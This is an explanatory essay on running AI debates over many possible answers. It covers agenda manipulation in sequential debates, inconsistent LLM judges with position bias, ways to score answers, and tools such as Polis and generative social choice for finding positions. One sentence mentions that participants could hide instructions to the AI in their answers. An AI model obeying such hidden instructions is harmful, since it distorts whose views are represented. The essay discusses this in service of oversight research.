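If five answers are too many for one debate, a service could pair them off in debates, with each winner facing the next answer. Every answer then gets an advocate, and the user compares only two at a time. Whether the best answer wins depends on how the user makes those comparisons and on who decides the order.

### Alaska or Bali

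In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues use the question "Where should I go on vacation?" to make the optimistic case. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob, who has heard her, answers Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Bob will beat any answer but the best by naming a better one, so Alice can win only by opening with the best destination. So in theory, a debate between two answers can settle a question with thousands of possible answers.

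Alice and Bob then debate whether Bali is better than Alaska. Alice says that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Alice can't switch to Hawaii to avoid losing, even if Hawaii is better than both. Bob wins because he only needed to name a better destination than Alaska.

That rule makes sense in training, where losing teaches Alice to open with Hawaii next time. It is less useful to someone who wants a holiday this year and ends up in Bali. Bob only had to beat Alaska, so his win doesn't show that Bali is the best choice. A service could fix this by letting new challengers argue against the winning choice until nobody can name a better one.

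A series of two-sided debates finds the best option if debaters are free to name any answer and the user's comparisons are consistent. Someone who prefers Hawaii to Bali and Bali to Alaska must also prefer Hawaii to Alaska, a property called transitivity. Each new winner then ranks above all the earlier ones, so no losing option can win later and the series must end with the best option.

### How the last option to enter can win

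Comparisons can be inconsistent even when the user judges every debate carefully. Suppose the resident from the traffic example cares equally about clean air, income for the town and ease of enforcement, and picks whichever policy does better on at least two of the three. This is how the policies compare:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Car ban | Congestion charge | Car park |
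| Income for the town | Congestion charge | Car park | Car ban |
| Ease of enforcement | Car park | Car ban | Congestion charge |

The ban beats the charge on air and enforcement, the charge beats the car park on air and income, and the car park beats the ban on income and enforcement. Whichever policy the resident picks, another one beats it by two criteria to one. Two debates are enough to give all three policies a hearing, and there are three possible orders:

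| First debate | Winner | Newcomer in the second debate | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or charge | Ban | Car park | Car park |
| Charge or car park | Charge | Ban | Ban |
| Car park or ban | Car park | Charge | Charge |

The last policy to enter always wins. An agenda-setter that wants the car park only has to hold it back until the second debate. The agenda-setter doesn't need to slant the wording or weaken a debater, and the resident will have heard a good case for every policy.

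Allowing more challengers doesn't help, because the policy that lost the first debate can return and beat the winner of the second. The series would never end by itself, so whoever stops it chooses the result.

This is easy to detect by holding a third debate on the pair that the first two left untested. If the car park has just won, for example, the third debate would show that the resident prefers the charge to it, even though the charge lost the first debate. Longer lists leave more pairs untested. With five policies, a knockout series takes four debates and skips six of the ten pairs.

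Such a pattern should also be fairly rare by chance. If each of the three criteria ranked the three policies in a random order, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce it, or about 6%. But an agenda-setter that can choose the policies could look for three that produce it.

### Committees that go round in circles

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the same problem for elections in the 18th century. If the three rows of the first table are voters instead of criteria, each voter has a sensible ranking, but a majority prefers the ban to the charge, the charge to the car park, and the car park to the ban. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. It has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other one head to head.

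Cycles don't arise when the options lie on a single scale, such as the size of a charge, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal. The ideal of the median (middle) voter then beats every other option. But most policies involve more than one scale.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) modelled options as points in a space with several dimensions. Each voter has an ideal point and always votes for whichever option is closer to it. McKelvey showed that if every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, a series of such votes can lead from any option to any other. An unbeatable option does exist when the voters' ideal points are arranged symmetrically around a central point, but such arrangements are rare.

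Imagine three councillors deciding how many streets to close and how many dollars to charge drivers. Ana wants to close 4 streets and charge $2, Ben wants 14 streets and $2, and Cleo wants 9 streets and $11. They judge a plan by its straight-line distance from their ideal, counting one street as much as one dollar. The chair proposes these plans in order:

| Plan | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Cleo's distance | Who prefers it to the plan before |
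|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 streets, $5 (starting plan) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | |
| 9 streets, no charge | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | Ana and Ben |
| 18 streets, $5 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 10.8 | Ben and Cleo |
| No streets, $15 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 9.8 | Ana and Cleo |

Every vote passes two to one, but all three councillors end up with a plan they like much less than the one they started with. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that outcomes like this can occur even if voters don't judge plans by distance, as long as their preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

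The chair in this example has a lot of power because nobody else can make a proposal. If Ana could propose going back to the starting plan, everyone would vote for it. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move votes toward the centre of the space than away from it. They argue that real agendas therefore rarely stray as far as this one and will probably end near the centre.

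Another safeguard is to vote on one dimension at a time. Shepsle considered this in response to McKelvey in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). The councillors would settle on 9 streets and then on $2, the median of their ideals on each question, and the order of proposals could not change that result. A debate service could split a question in the same way, although whoever split it would gain some influence.

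An agenda-setter can control the outcome even when voters look ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models legislators who anticipate what the agenda-setter will propose next. The setter can't commit to future proposals, but still gets its favorite outcome whatever the initial default. The result depends on a condition called manipulability, which holds when there is a wide range of possible policies.

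### Take it or leave it

An agenda-setter can also gain from a single debate, even when the user's preferences are consistent. Suppose the town has no congestion charge, the agenda-setter wants a $10 charge, and the resident thinks $4 would be ideal and prefers whichever option is closer to that. The resident would vote against a $10 charge, because it is $6 from the ideal and having no charge is only $4 from it. But the resident would vote for a charge of $7.90, which is $3.90 from the ideal.

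The agenda-setter can therefore get almost $8 accepted, about twice what the resident wants. In general, if the default is below the user's ideal, the highest charge that can pass is:

limit = 2 × user's ideal − default

If the town already charged $2, the limit would fall to $6. If it charged $4, the resident would reject any increase.

This is a simple case of the model in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They had in mind officials, such as school superintendents, who want the largest budget that voters will approve. In Oregon, school boards needed voters' permission to spend more than a legal limit tied to the district's spending in 1916. The lower that limit, the worse the consequences of voting no, and the more a board could ask for. Romer and Rosenthal reached the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if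 officials can raise some tax without asking them, because voting no then has milder consequences.

The model assumes that the setter knows what voters want, that there is only one vote, and that nobody else can make a proposal. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that this puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But some of these assumptions fit an AI service fairly well. The service may already know roughly what a user will accept, and a user who asks one question may hear only one debate.

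The ban on other proposals is the easiest part to change. If the debater arguing for "no" could propose $4, the resident would choose that over $7.90, and no other charge could then beat it. When the possible answers lie on a single scale, a series of two-sided debates should work well if someone other than the agenda-setter can propose an answer.

### Does one person behave like a committee?

The voting results apply less directly to a single user. A committee can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though every member is consistent, because a different majority can win each vote. A single person, such as the resident, can avoid such a cycle by scoring each policy on air, income and enforcement and comparing the totals, instead of counting the criteria on which each policy wins. Totals can always be ranked, so they can't form a cycle.

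So McKelvey's theorem doesn't show that a service could lead any user to any conclusion. The danger is greatest for a user who counts criteria, or whose priorities change from one debate to the next. Such changes seem likely because each debater talks about the criteria on which its policy beats the other one. A resident might think mostly about enforcement in one debate and income in the next.

A user may also remember earlier debates and notice the inconsistency, which a committee with a changing majority can't do in the same way. It is hard to say how often such inconsistencies would arise. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research showing that human preferences can be intransitive, but the experiments with human judges of AI debates have compared only two answers at a time, so they couldn't have revealed a cycle.

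In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked an AI judge to compare each pair of answers that three models had written to the same request. They repeated this over many requests and several groups of models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) on 4% to 8% of requests, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

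These judges are several years old, and newer models are probably more consistent. But GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three answers were about equally good, which is also when a user is most likely to want a debate.

Part of the problem was bias toward an answer's position on the page. This bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of requests. With GPT-4-Turbo, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than judging each pair once in a random order. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles when position didn't affect its choices.

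Xu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced judges' position bias but increased the number of cycles, and that allowing ties increased both. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found that reasoning led to more cycles in pairwise comparisons, even though it made the judges more accurate. This may be because a judge that reasons more finds a different good reason for each choice.

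When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the requests, the cycles disappeared. That is reassuring for someone ranking AI models, but a user with one question has nothing to average over.

In 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that when AI debaters spoke in turn, the AI judge favored the second one. If each newcomer in a series of debates replied to the previous winner, it might gain from speaking second as well as from entering late.

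In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues point out that debate isn't working if every new statement swings the judge's view, even at the end. They propose checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion at different points. A service could do the same after each debate in a series and warn users who have sided with the newly introduced side every time.

### Debating every pair

A round robin, in which every answer debates every other, is the most direct protection against a rigged order. In the traffic example, each policy would win one debate and lose one. The resident would learn that the three policies are tied on the resident's own criteria, which is more useful than a winner that depends on the order.

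A round robin needs some way to turn the results into a ranking. Xu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *β* and assumes that:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*βⱼ* − *βᵢ*))

The model finds the strengths that best fit all the results. When the researchers ranked 20 AI models this way, the ranking agreed slightly better with human preferences than one that compared every model with the same opponent. One measure of agreement rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and another from 82.1% to 86.3%. Rankings based on a single opponent also depended heavily on which opponent the researchers chose, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 possible rankings.

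Debating every pair of five answers takes ten debates, so a user who spent ten minutes on each would be listening for an hour and forty minutes. Xu and colleagues cut the number of comparisons by matching each new model against others of similar strength, but this requires the others to be ranked already, so it would save few debates with five untested answers.

A round robin also doesn't stop the agenda-setter from influencing the result through the list of answers. The Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, shows how. In the traffic example, each policy gets three points over the three criteria. Now add a smaller car park that ranks just below the original one on every criterion:

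| Policy | Points with three policies | Points with four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Car ban | 3 | 4 |
| Congestion charge | 3 | 5 |
| Car park | 3 | 6 |
| Smaller car park | – | 3 |

The original car park now wins, although the first three policies haven't changed and no sensible person would choose the new policy. In *Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, Feld and Grofman examine this kind of manipulation, in which the result depends on which alternatives are included in the count.

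Changing the formula doesn't fully solve this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it affects all methods that use only rankings, always produce a consistent order and respect unanimous preferences, except those that let a single voter decide the outcome. For the resident, letting a single voter decide would mean, for example, choosing on clean air alone and ignoring income and enforcement.

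### Scoring each answer separately

Scores avoid Arrow's result because they show how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. A resident who gave each policy a mark out of ten could compare the marks in any order, and adding a smaller car park to the list wouldn't have to change the existing marks.

AI judges seem more consistent when they score answers one at a time. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, some methods of doing this produced no cycles, and others produced very few compared with judging pairs.

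However, a consistent score can still be wrong, especially if the judge hears only one side. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tested this with 100 primary-school maths questions and a small AI judge. In one arrangement, the judge read a single argument for an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was right. In another, two AIs debated. The researchers wanted to know how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth, which they define as:

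advantage = log(probability given to the true answer) − log(probability given to the false answer)

The judge hears an AI argue for an answer, then gives the probability that the answer is right. If it believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the truthful AI's advantage is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The judge finds both answers likely, although only one can be right.

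Debate gave the truth a larger advantage than any other method tested. Judges given a single argument did no better than judges working alone. The experiment was small and the questions were easy, but the result makes sense, because five policies, each presented only by its own advocate, might all score eight out of ten.

A service could combine the two methods by giving each policy its own short debate between an advocate and a critic, then having the user score the policy. Five policies would need five debates, only one more than a knockout series, and the order should matter less. The user would have to apply the same standards throughout, which is hard because a plan can look better after a bad one. It would help to let the user revise all the scores at the end and to have the critics compare each policy with the same alternative, such as leaving the streets as they are.

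### More than two debaters at once

A service could put all the advocates into one debate instead of running several. Irving and colleagues considered a game with more than two players, in which a new pair of agents makes each round of statements and the judge decides which agent in each pair did better. An agent would then have no reason to defend another agent's earlier mistake.

Irving and colleagues saw two difficulties with debates among more than two agents. First, the judge has to assess statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall. An amateur can tell who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes. Second, the agents may be harder to train. A computer can efficiently solve a game between two players with opposed interests if it can list all the strategies. With more players, the problem belongs to a harder class called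 PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Irving and colleagues still thought that debates with many agents might be more powerful if researchers could overcome both problems.

The training problem matters less for a service that uses existing models and tells each one what to defend. The judging problem remains, and the user can't rely on agreement among the debaters to solve it. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues warn in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that a consensus or majority can hide that one agent dominated the discussion, that others flattered it, or that they all agreed too soon.

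*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested a debate with many voices on forty people, mostly students. They explored eight questions, such as whether schools should ban TikTok. For half the questions, they used a system in which GPT-4 created characters with different professions, such as a teacher or a school administrator, who took turns arguing. Users could choose, edit and add characters. For the other half, they used a search engine that showed arguments for and against side by side. An eye tracker recorded what they read.

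The revised analysis found no advantage for the debate system over the search engine in reducing people's bias toward what they already believed, although the original abstract had reported one. Adjusted for the number of characters on each side, the share of reading time people gave to opposing arguments was 52% in the debate system and 54% in the search engine. People's opinions also moved slightly less after the debates. Neither difference was statistically significant.

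The likely reason is that users chose the debaters. On average, they picked about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who picked more opponents tended to change their minds more, but they may already have been more open to persuasion. Shi and colleagues left out sessions in which people had read only one side, so the figures may overstate how well the debate system worked in practice.

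People most prone to seek confirmation of their views seemed to avoid opposing arguments less in the debate system, though the evidence was weak. In interviews, users said the characters were easier to relate to than research articles. One changed their mind about animal testing after reading that other technologies could produce similar data. But others complained that long debates became repetitive, and that the characters didn't go into detail or offer concrete solutions.

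This experiment provides limited evidence about many-sided questions. All eight questions could be answered yes or no, so adding characters gave users more reasons for the same two answers. The two systems also differed in both the number of voices and the source of their arguments, since one generated its arguments and the other retrieved them from the web. A better test would give users a question with five possible policies and compare five advocates with a series of two-sided debates.

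A multi-sided debate doesn't have to produce a winner. The 2018 game lets an agent argue that the options can't be compared. In the holiday example, Bob could defeat that argument only by finding an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset for the user. When the resident's criteria form a cycle, a debater who said there was no best policy would be right.

KITA AI, a system for policymakers, makes room for that conclusion. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe how it works:

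1. An AI model proposes a list of people whom a policy would affect, along with the values each of them holds. The user can supply the list instead.
2. AI agents playing these people make proposals and object to each other's. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it succeeds if nobody answers it.
3. The system reports which proposals survive and how each looks under different sets of values, including the United Nations' development goals.

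If the agents still disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement instead of forcing a compromise. For the traffic question, it could report that the ban is best for clean air, the charge is best for income, and the car park is easiest to enforce. The resident would then have to decide which of these matters most, a choice that a knockout series would have hidden.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe the system but don't test whether it helps people make better decisions. They warn that the agents carry the biases of the models behind them. They say that experts should interpret the results and that nobody should treat the debate as a public consultation. They add that if the first step leaves out an important voice, the later steps can't recover it.

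## Can an AI find the positions worth debating?

A debate with several sides, in any format, needs a list of answers to start from. A resident who asks what the town should do about traffic in its centre probably doesn't have one, so the service has to write it, most likely with an AI model. That means thinking of possible answers, merging those that are essentially the same, and choosing the few that deserve an advocate.

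### Three standards, three lists

An answer might deserve an advocate because many people hold it, because good evidence supports it, or because the user hasn't considered it yet. Suppose the service knows this about five answers to the traffic question:

| Answer | Residents who favour it | Evidence that it cuts traffic | Has the user considered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a car park | 45% | Weak | Yes |
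| Leave the streets alone | 30% | None | Yes |
| Ban cars | 15% | Good | Yes |
| Congestion charge | 6% | Strong | No |
| Deliveries only at night | 4% | Untested | No |

If there are only two advocates, choosing positions by popularity gives the car park and leaving the streets alone. Choosing by evidence gives the charge and the ban, and by novelty, the charge and night deliveries.

Each standard has weaknesses. Popularity works against new ideas because few residents have heard of them. The evidence column is based on the assumption that cutting traffic is the goal, so leaving the streets alone can never come out best, and evidence about traffic can't show whether charging drivers is fair. Novelty lets in almost anything, including impractical ideas that most users have never considered, such as moving the whole town five miles east.

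Wikipedia's neutrality policy combines popularity and evidence. Editors should cover every verifiable view that carries enough weight and make clear how much support each has. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this policy to train a model at Google, but they gave a widespread moral view the same standing as a scientific study. They aimed to help people understand each other, which an encyclopedia doesn't have to do. Their best model scored 99.1% for overall neutrality, but they leave open how to find the views to include.

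### What models come up with

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments that people and models make about the same questions. They took 1,039 essays from 195 New York Times debates, in which several invited writers answered each question, and had five models write essays on those questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Another model identified each essay's main argument (the overall claim it defends) and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human checkers about overlap 93% of the time.

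When the models received only the question, they mostly made the same argument. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

An argument counts as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. Bigger groups have more chances to overlap, so Kim and colleagues calculate the share that would be unique if they drew the same number of arguments, *m*, from each group:

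*U* = average of C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, *d* is how many of the others overlap with a given argument, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose nine people write essays, two of them make the same argument, and *m* is 5. Each of the two matching arguments has a C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 50% chance of being unique in the sample, and the other seven are certain to be unique. The average is 89%. If five models all make the same argument, the average is zero.

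The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. Each model wrote several essays per question, but the comparison used only one representative argument from each, which removed any variety within a model. The newspaper presumably also invited writers who would disagree. Still, a service that asks five different models for one answer each probably won't get five different answers.

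Asking for variety helps. The researchers told each model to write about five essays per debate, matching the number of human writers, and to make them as different as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But a typical model found only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. All five models together found 73.9%. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several writers shared, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer made.

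One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. By default, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop aiming for total sterility. When asked for variety, four of them also argued that social pressures and advertising had created the obsession. Only one model pointed out that ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures, as one of the nine human writers had.

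A model that can write only five essays has few chances to cover every argument, so asking for thirty answers might work better. The longer list would also contain more arguments that the human writers hadn't made. Between 40% and 52% of the varied arguments had no counterpart in the human essays. The study measured how different the arguments were but not their quality, so some of these may be good ideas that a handful of writers missed, and others may be padding.

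Several main arguments can also support the same position. One writer may oppose a car ban because of its effect on shops, and another because of its effect on disabled visitors. About half of the debates were yes/no questions, and the models covered both sides of these. By default, 56.1% of their essays supported the proposition and 34.5% opposed it. The missing arguments would therefore affect how well each side made its case, but not which sides took part.

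On open questions, different main arguments are more likely to be different answers. The five models together found 69.7% of the human arguments on these questions, compared with 79.0% on yes/no questions. They tended to miss specific examples and narrower proposals. In the traffic case, a model might list a car ban and a congestion charge but miss the option of closing one street when children arrive at school.

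Using an AI to choose from the list could make this worse. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, some trained on people's preferences between texts. In debates with both shared and one-off human arguments, the evaluators favoured essays with shared arguments 59% to 75% of the time. Shared arguments may well be better on average, but a service that ranked answers this way would tend to discard the unusual ones it had searched for.

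### Telling two positions apart

A long list is useful only if its entries differ. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when opinions differ. The researchers took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that organises debates into points for and against. GPT-4o then rewrote each opinion five ways in the style of Reddit comments. The researchers could then mix several passages together and know how many separate opinions they contained.

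| Task | Best model | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a text | 36.2% | 29.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a passage to its original opinion | 85.4% | 74.8% | 90.6% |
| Identify which side most passages support | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.6% |

Counting the opinions in a text was the hardest task. On the 47 texts that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. One text had eight passages but only four opinions. Four of its passages made the same argument, that pressure to conform at school harms students' mental health.

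People weren't much good at counting either, with answers off by 1.01 on average, slightly worse than GPT-4o mini's 0.94. This suggests that the number of opinions in a text is partly a matter of judgement. For instance, models confused the opinion that trophy hunting helps conservation with the one that it benefits local communities, and someone could reasonably treat these as one position or two. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

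How to count positions for a debate depends on what the user has to decide. A town council would have to choose between banning cars every day and banning them only on Saturdays, so those are different positions. If two speeches argue for the same ban in different words, giving each an advocate would take a place from another answer. A practical test is whether someone could accept one answer and reject the other.

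### Asking people

Another way to find positions is to collect them from people. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis*, describe a platform meant to make public deliberation possible on a large scale. Its development began in 2012, and according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), people have used it in thousands of conversations. One of them helped Taiwan decide how to regulate Uber. A conversation works like this:

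1. An organiser introduces the topic and writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
3. They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.
4. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into groups.
5. A report shows what each group thinks and where the groups agree.

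The method can produce answers that neither the organiser nor a model would have produced alone, but the organiser and the software still influence which answers spread. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 of these conversations. Organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation, and in about half of the conversations they set the software to hide new statements until someone approved them.

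The software also decides what people see next. It draws statements at random, but some have a much better chance than others. Under the formula that Polis was meant to use from 2018 to early 2025, and again since July 2026, a statement's weight in the draw is:

weight = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × novelty bonus]²

In this formula, *a* is the number of people who agreed plus one, divided by the number of votes plus two, which is roughly the share who agreed. *p* is roughly the share who passed, and *E* measures how strongly the statement divides people. The novelty bonus shrinks as votes come in. If the first ten voters all agree, *a* is 11/12, and if they all disagree, it is 1/12. Squaring makes the first statement 121 times as likely to come up next, if the two are otherwise alike. A congestion charge that the first ten voters disliked would therefore rarely reach the people who might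 support it. That may suit an organiser who wants to find common ground, but it is a drawback in a search for neglected answers.

The groups on a Polis map aren't a ready-made list of sides either, because people who vote alike on many statements may want different policies. Finding two groups is also not good evidence that a question has two sides. The software can form only two to five groups, and it formed two in about three-quarters of the conversations. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards.

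### Writing answers that nobody submitted

Polis can report only statements that someone wrote. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use an AI to write new ones that groups of people would support. Suppose 100 residents describe their views on traffic and the town wants five statements, so each should represent 20 people. The method goes as follows:

1. The AI looks for a statement that 20 residents would rate as highly as possible, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
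2. It predicts how every resident would rate that statement.
3. The 20 who would like it most are now represented, and the process sets them aside.
4. The process repeats with the remaining residents until there are five statements.

If the AI does its part perfectly, the result has a property called balanced justified representation. This guarantees that if 20 or more residents would all rate some other statement at least "excellent", at least one of them has a statement that they rate "excellent" or better. The same holds for any other rating, and for every statement that anyone could write, including those nobody has thought of.

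To prove the guarantee, suppose it failed for a group of 20. When the process set aside the first member of that group, all 20 were still available, so the AI could have written the statement they would all rate "excellent". It must therefore have chosen a statement that its 20 supporters rated at least as highly. The member set aside was one of those supporters, so the guarantee could not have failed.

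Fish and colleagues tried this with 100 Americans' views on abortion, using GPT-4o. The AI's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A second group of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

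When GPT-4o simply read everyone's answers and wrote five statements, the figure was 78, so the algorithm made only a modest difference. Asking people at all may matter as much. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, tested this with 41 people's suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, with an AI estimating the ratings, people's average satisfaction was:

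- 2.54 when GPT-4o knew only the topic;
- 3.06 when it also read the suggestions;
- 3.54 with the improved algorithm.

The pattern didn't hold for patients' reviews of an obesity drug. GPT-4o did worse when it read the reviews than when it didn't, although the algorithm still did best.

The method finds statements that represent people, and these may not be the best positions to debate. Three of the five abortion statements were clearly pro-choice, because most participants were. In the traffic case, three of five advocates might argue for slightly different car parks. Small groups can also go unrepresented. Five people in the second group rated a statement that abortion should always be a crime "exceptionally", higher than the one they had received, but the method's guarantee covers only groups of 20 or more. Because the AI writes statements for opinions that people already have, the method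 can't find a good policy that nobody yet supports.

The guarantee also weakens as the AI makes mistakes, and a participant could hide instructions to the AI in their answer. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues therefore suggest that participants vote on each other's statements as well as the AI's. The organisers would reject the AI's list if a participant's statement revealed a large group that the AI had ignored.

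All this takes time that a single user doesn't have. A service could do it in advance for common questions, or have AI agents stand in for people. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a website where each agent stood in for its user and gave opinions based on what it remembered about them. These opinions were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those that agents wrote after interviewing their users on the topic (0.649). Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase, which suggests that their opinions came more from the model than from their users.

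### Fringe views and more reading

A longer list of positions takes longer to read and is more likely to include fringe views. Reading time is the easier problem, because the user could skim one line on each of ten answers in a minute and choose which to hear debated. Boehmer and colleagues also let the organiser set a word limit for the whole list, which their algorithm divides among as many statements as necessary. In their tests, a version that always wrote five statements of any length produced lists two to three times as long, and people's estimated satisfaction was lower.

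Requiring a minimum level of support can keep out fringe views. With five statements, the method of Fish and colleagues guarantees a place only to views shared by at least a fifth of people. But in the traffic example, only 6% of residents favour the congestion charge, so guaranteeing it a place would take 17 statements. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) note in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that such rules can drop new but very unpopular ideas.

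They compared several rules for picking a few opinions, using Americans' views on protest. On the controversial questions, picking the most popular opinions left about as many people, or more, without an opinion they approved of as picking at random did. Proportional rules did better when there was room for only two or three opinions. Another rule was meant to produce variety by limiting how far any omitted opinion could be from the nearest chosen one, but it didn't guarantee that large groups would be represented. None of the rules depended on whether an opinion was true.

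Another reply is to include unpopular views but show how unpopular they are. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. Giving both opinions statements of the same length would be misleading, so their rule gives the majority's opinion nine-tenths of the words. That makes sense for a summary of public opinion, but in a debate it would leave the minority little time to show that the majority is wrong. It would be better to give both advocates equal time and tell the user how many people hold each view.

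Evidence is a better filter than popularity for factual claims. It would exclude a popular claim that is plainly false and keep an unpopular policy that has worked elsewhere. But evidence is little help in filtering value judgments, such as the view that drivers should be free to go wherever they like, so a minimum level of support may be the only practical limit for those.

A service can combine standards. With three places, it could give one to the most popular answer, one to the answer with the best evidence, and one to something the user hasn't considered. In the traffic example, these would be the car park, the congestion charge and night deliveries. That would leave out the car ban, which came second on evidence and third on popularity, so the user should at least see it on the list and be able to ask for a debate about it.

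## Should the user, the company, the AI or an outside body set the question?

Even with a good list of answers, someone has to choose which ones to debate and how to word the proposition. This could be the user, the company that runs the service, an AI, or an outside body such as a citizens' panel. Political scientists have long studied the same choice in elections and parliaments, and many regard it as a form of power.

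### Why political scientists call it power

Schattschneider (1960), in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, argued that the outcome of politics depends on which of many possible conflicts becomes the dominant one. Each issue divides people differently, so allies on one issue may be opponents on another. Suppose a town has 100 voters with these views:

| | Wants low taxes | Wants more public spending |
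|---|---|---|
| Wants fewer cars in the centre | 35 | 25 |
| Wants to keep cars in the centre | 30 | 10 |

If 60 percent of voters want fewer cars and 65 percent want low taxes, a candidate who wants to keep both cars and low taxes can go from losing to winning by making the election about taxes instead of cars, without changing anyone's mind. The wording of a question about a congestion charge can shift the subject in the same way. "Should drivers pay a charge to reduce traffic?" makes it a question about cars, and "Should the town introduce a new tax on driving?" makes it one about taxes.

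Schattschneider contrasted politics with college debating, where the opponents agree on the issue beforehand. Political opponents rarely agree on it, he argued, because "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". AIs in a debate accept the issue they are given, as college debaters do, so whoever defines it has used that power before the debate begins.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related argument in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Other researchers, including Robert Dahl, had measured power by looking at who got their way in important city decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people also have power if they can limit public discussion to issues that don't threaten them. They gave the example of a professor who plans to attack a policy at a faculty meeting and then says nothing, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. Anyone who studied only the votes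 at that meeting would miss the conflict.

Matthew Crenson later looked for this kind of power in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to US Steel, which dominated Gary's economy and hardly needed to mention the issue.

Critics replied that decisions nobody made are hard to study, because an issue that powerful people have suppressed can look the same as one that nobody cares about. AI debates have this problem too. If no side argues for a congestion charge, the transcript doesn't show whether the company excluded it, the model didn't think of it, or there wasn't room for it.

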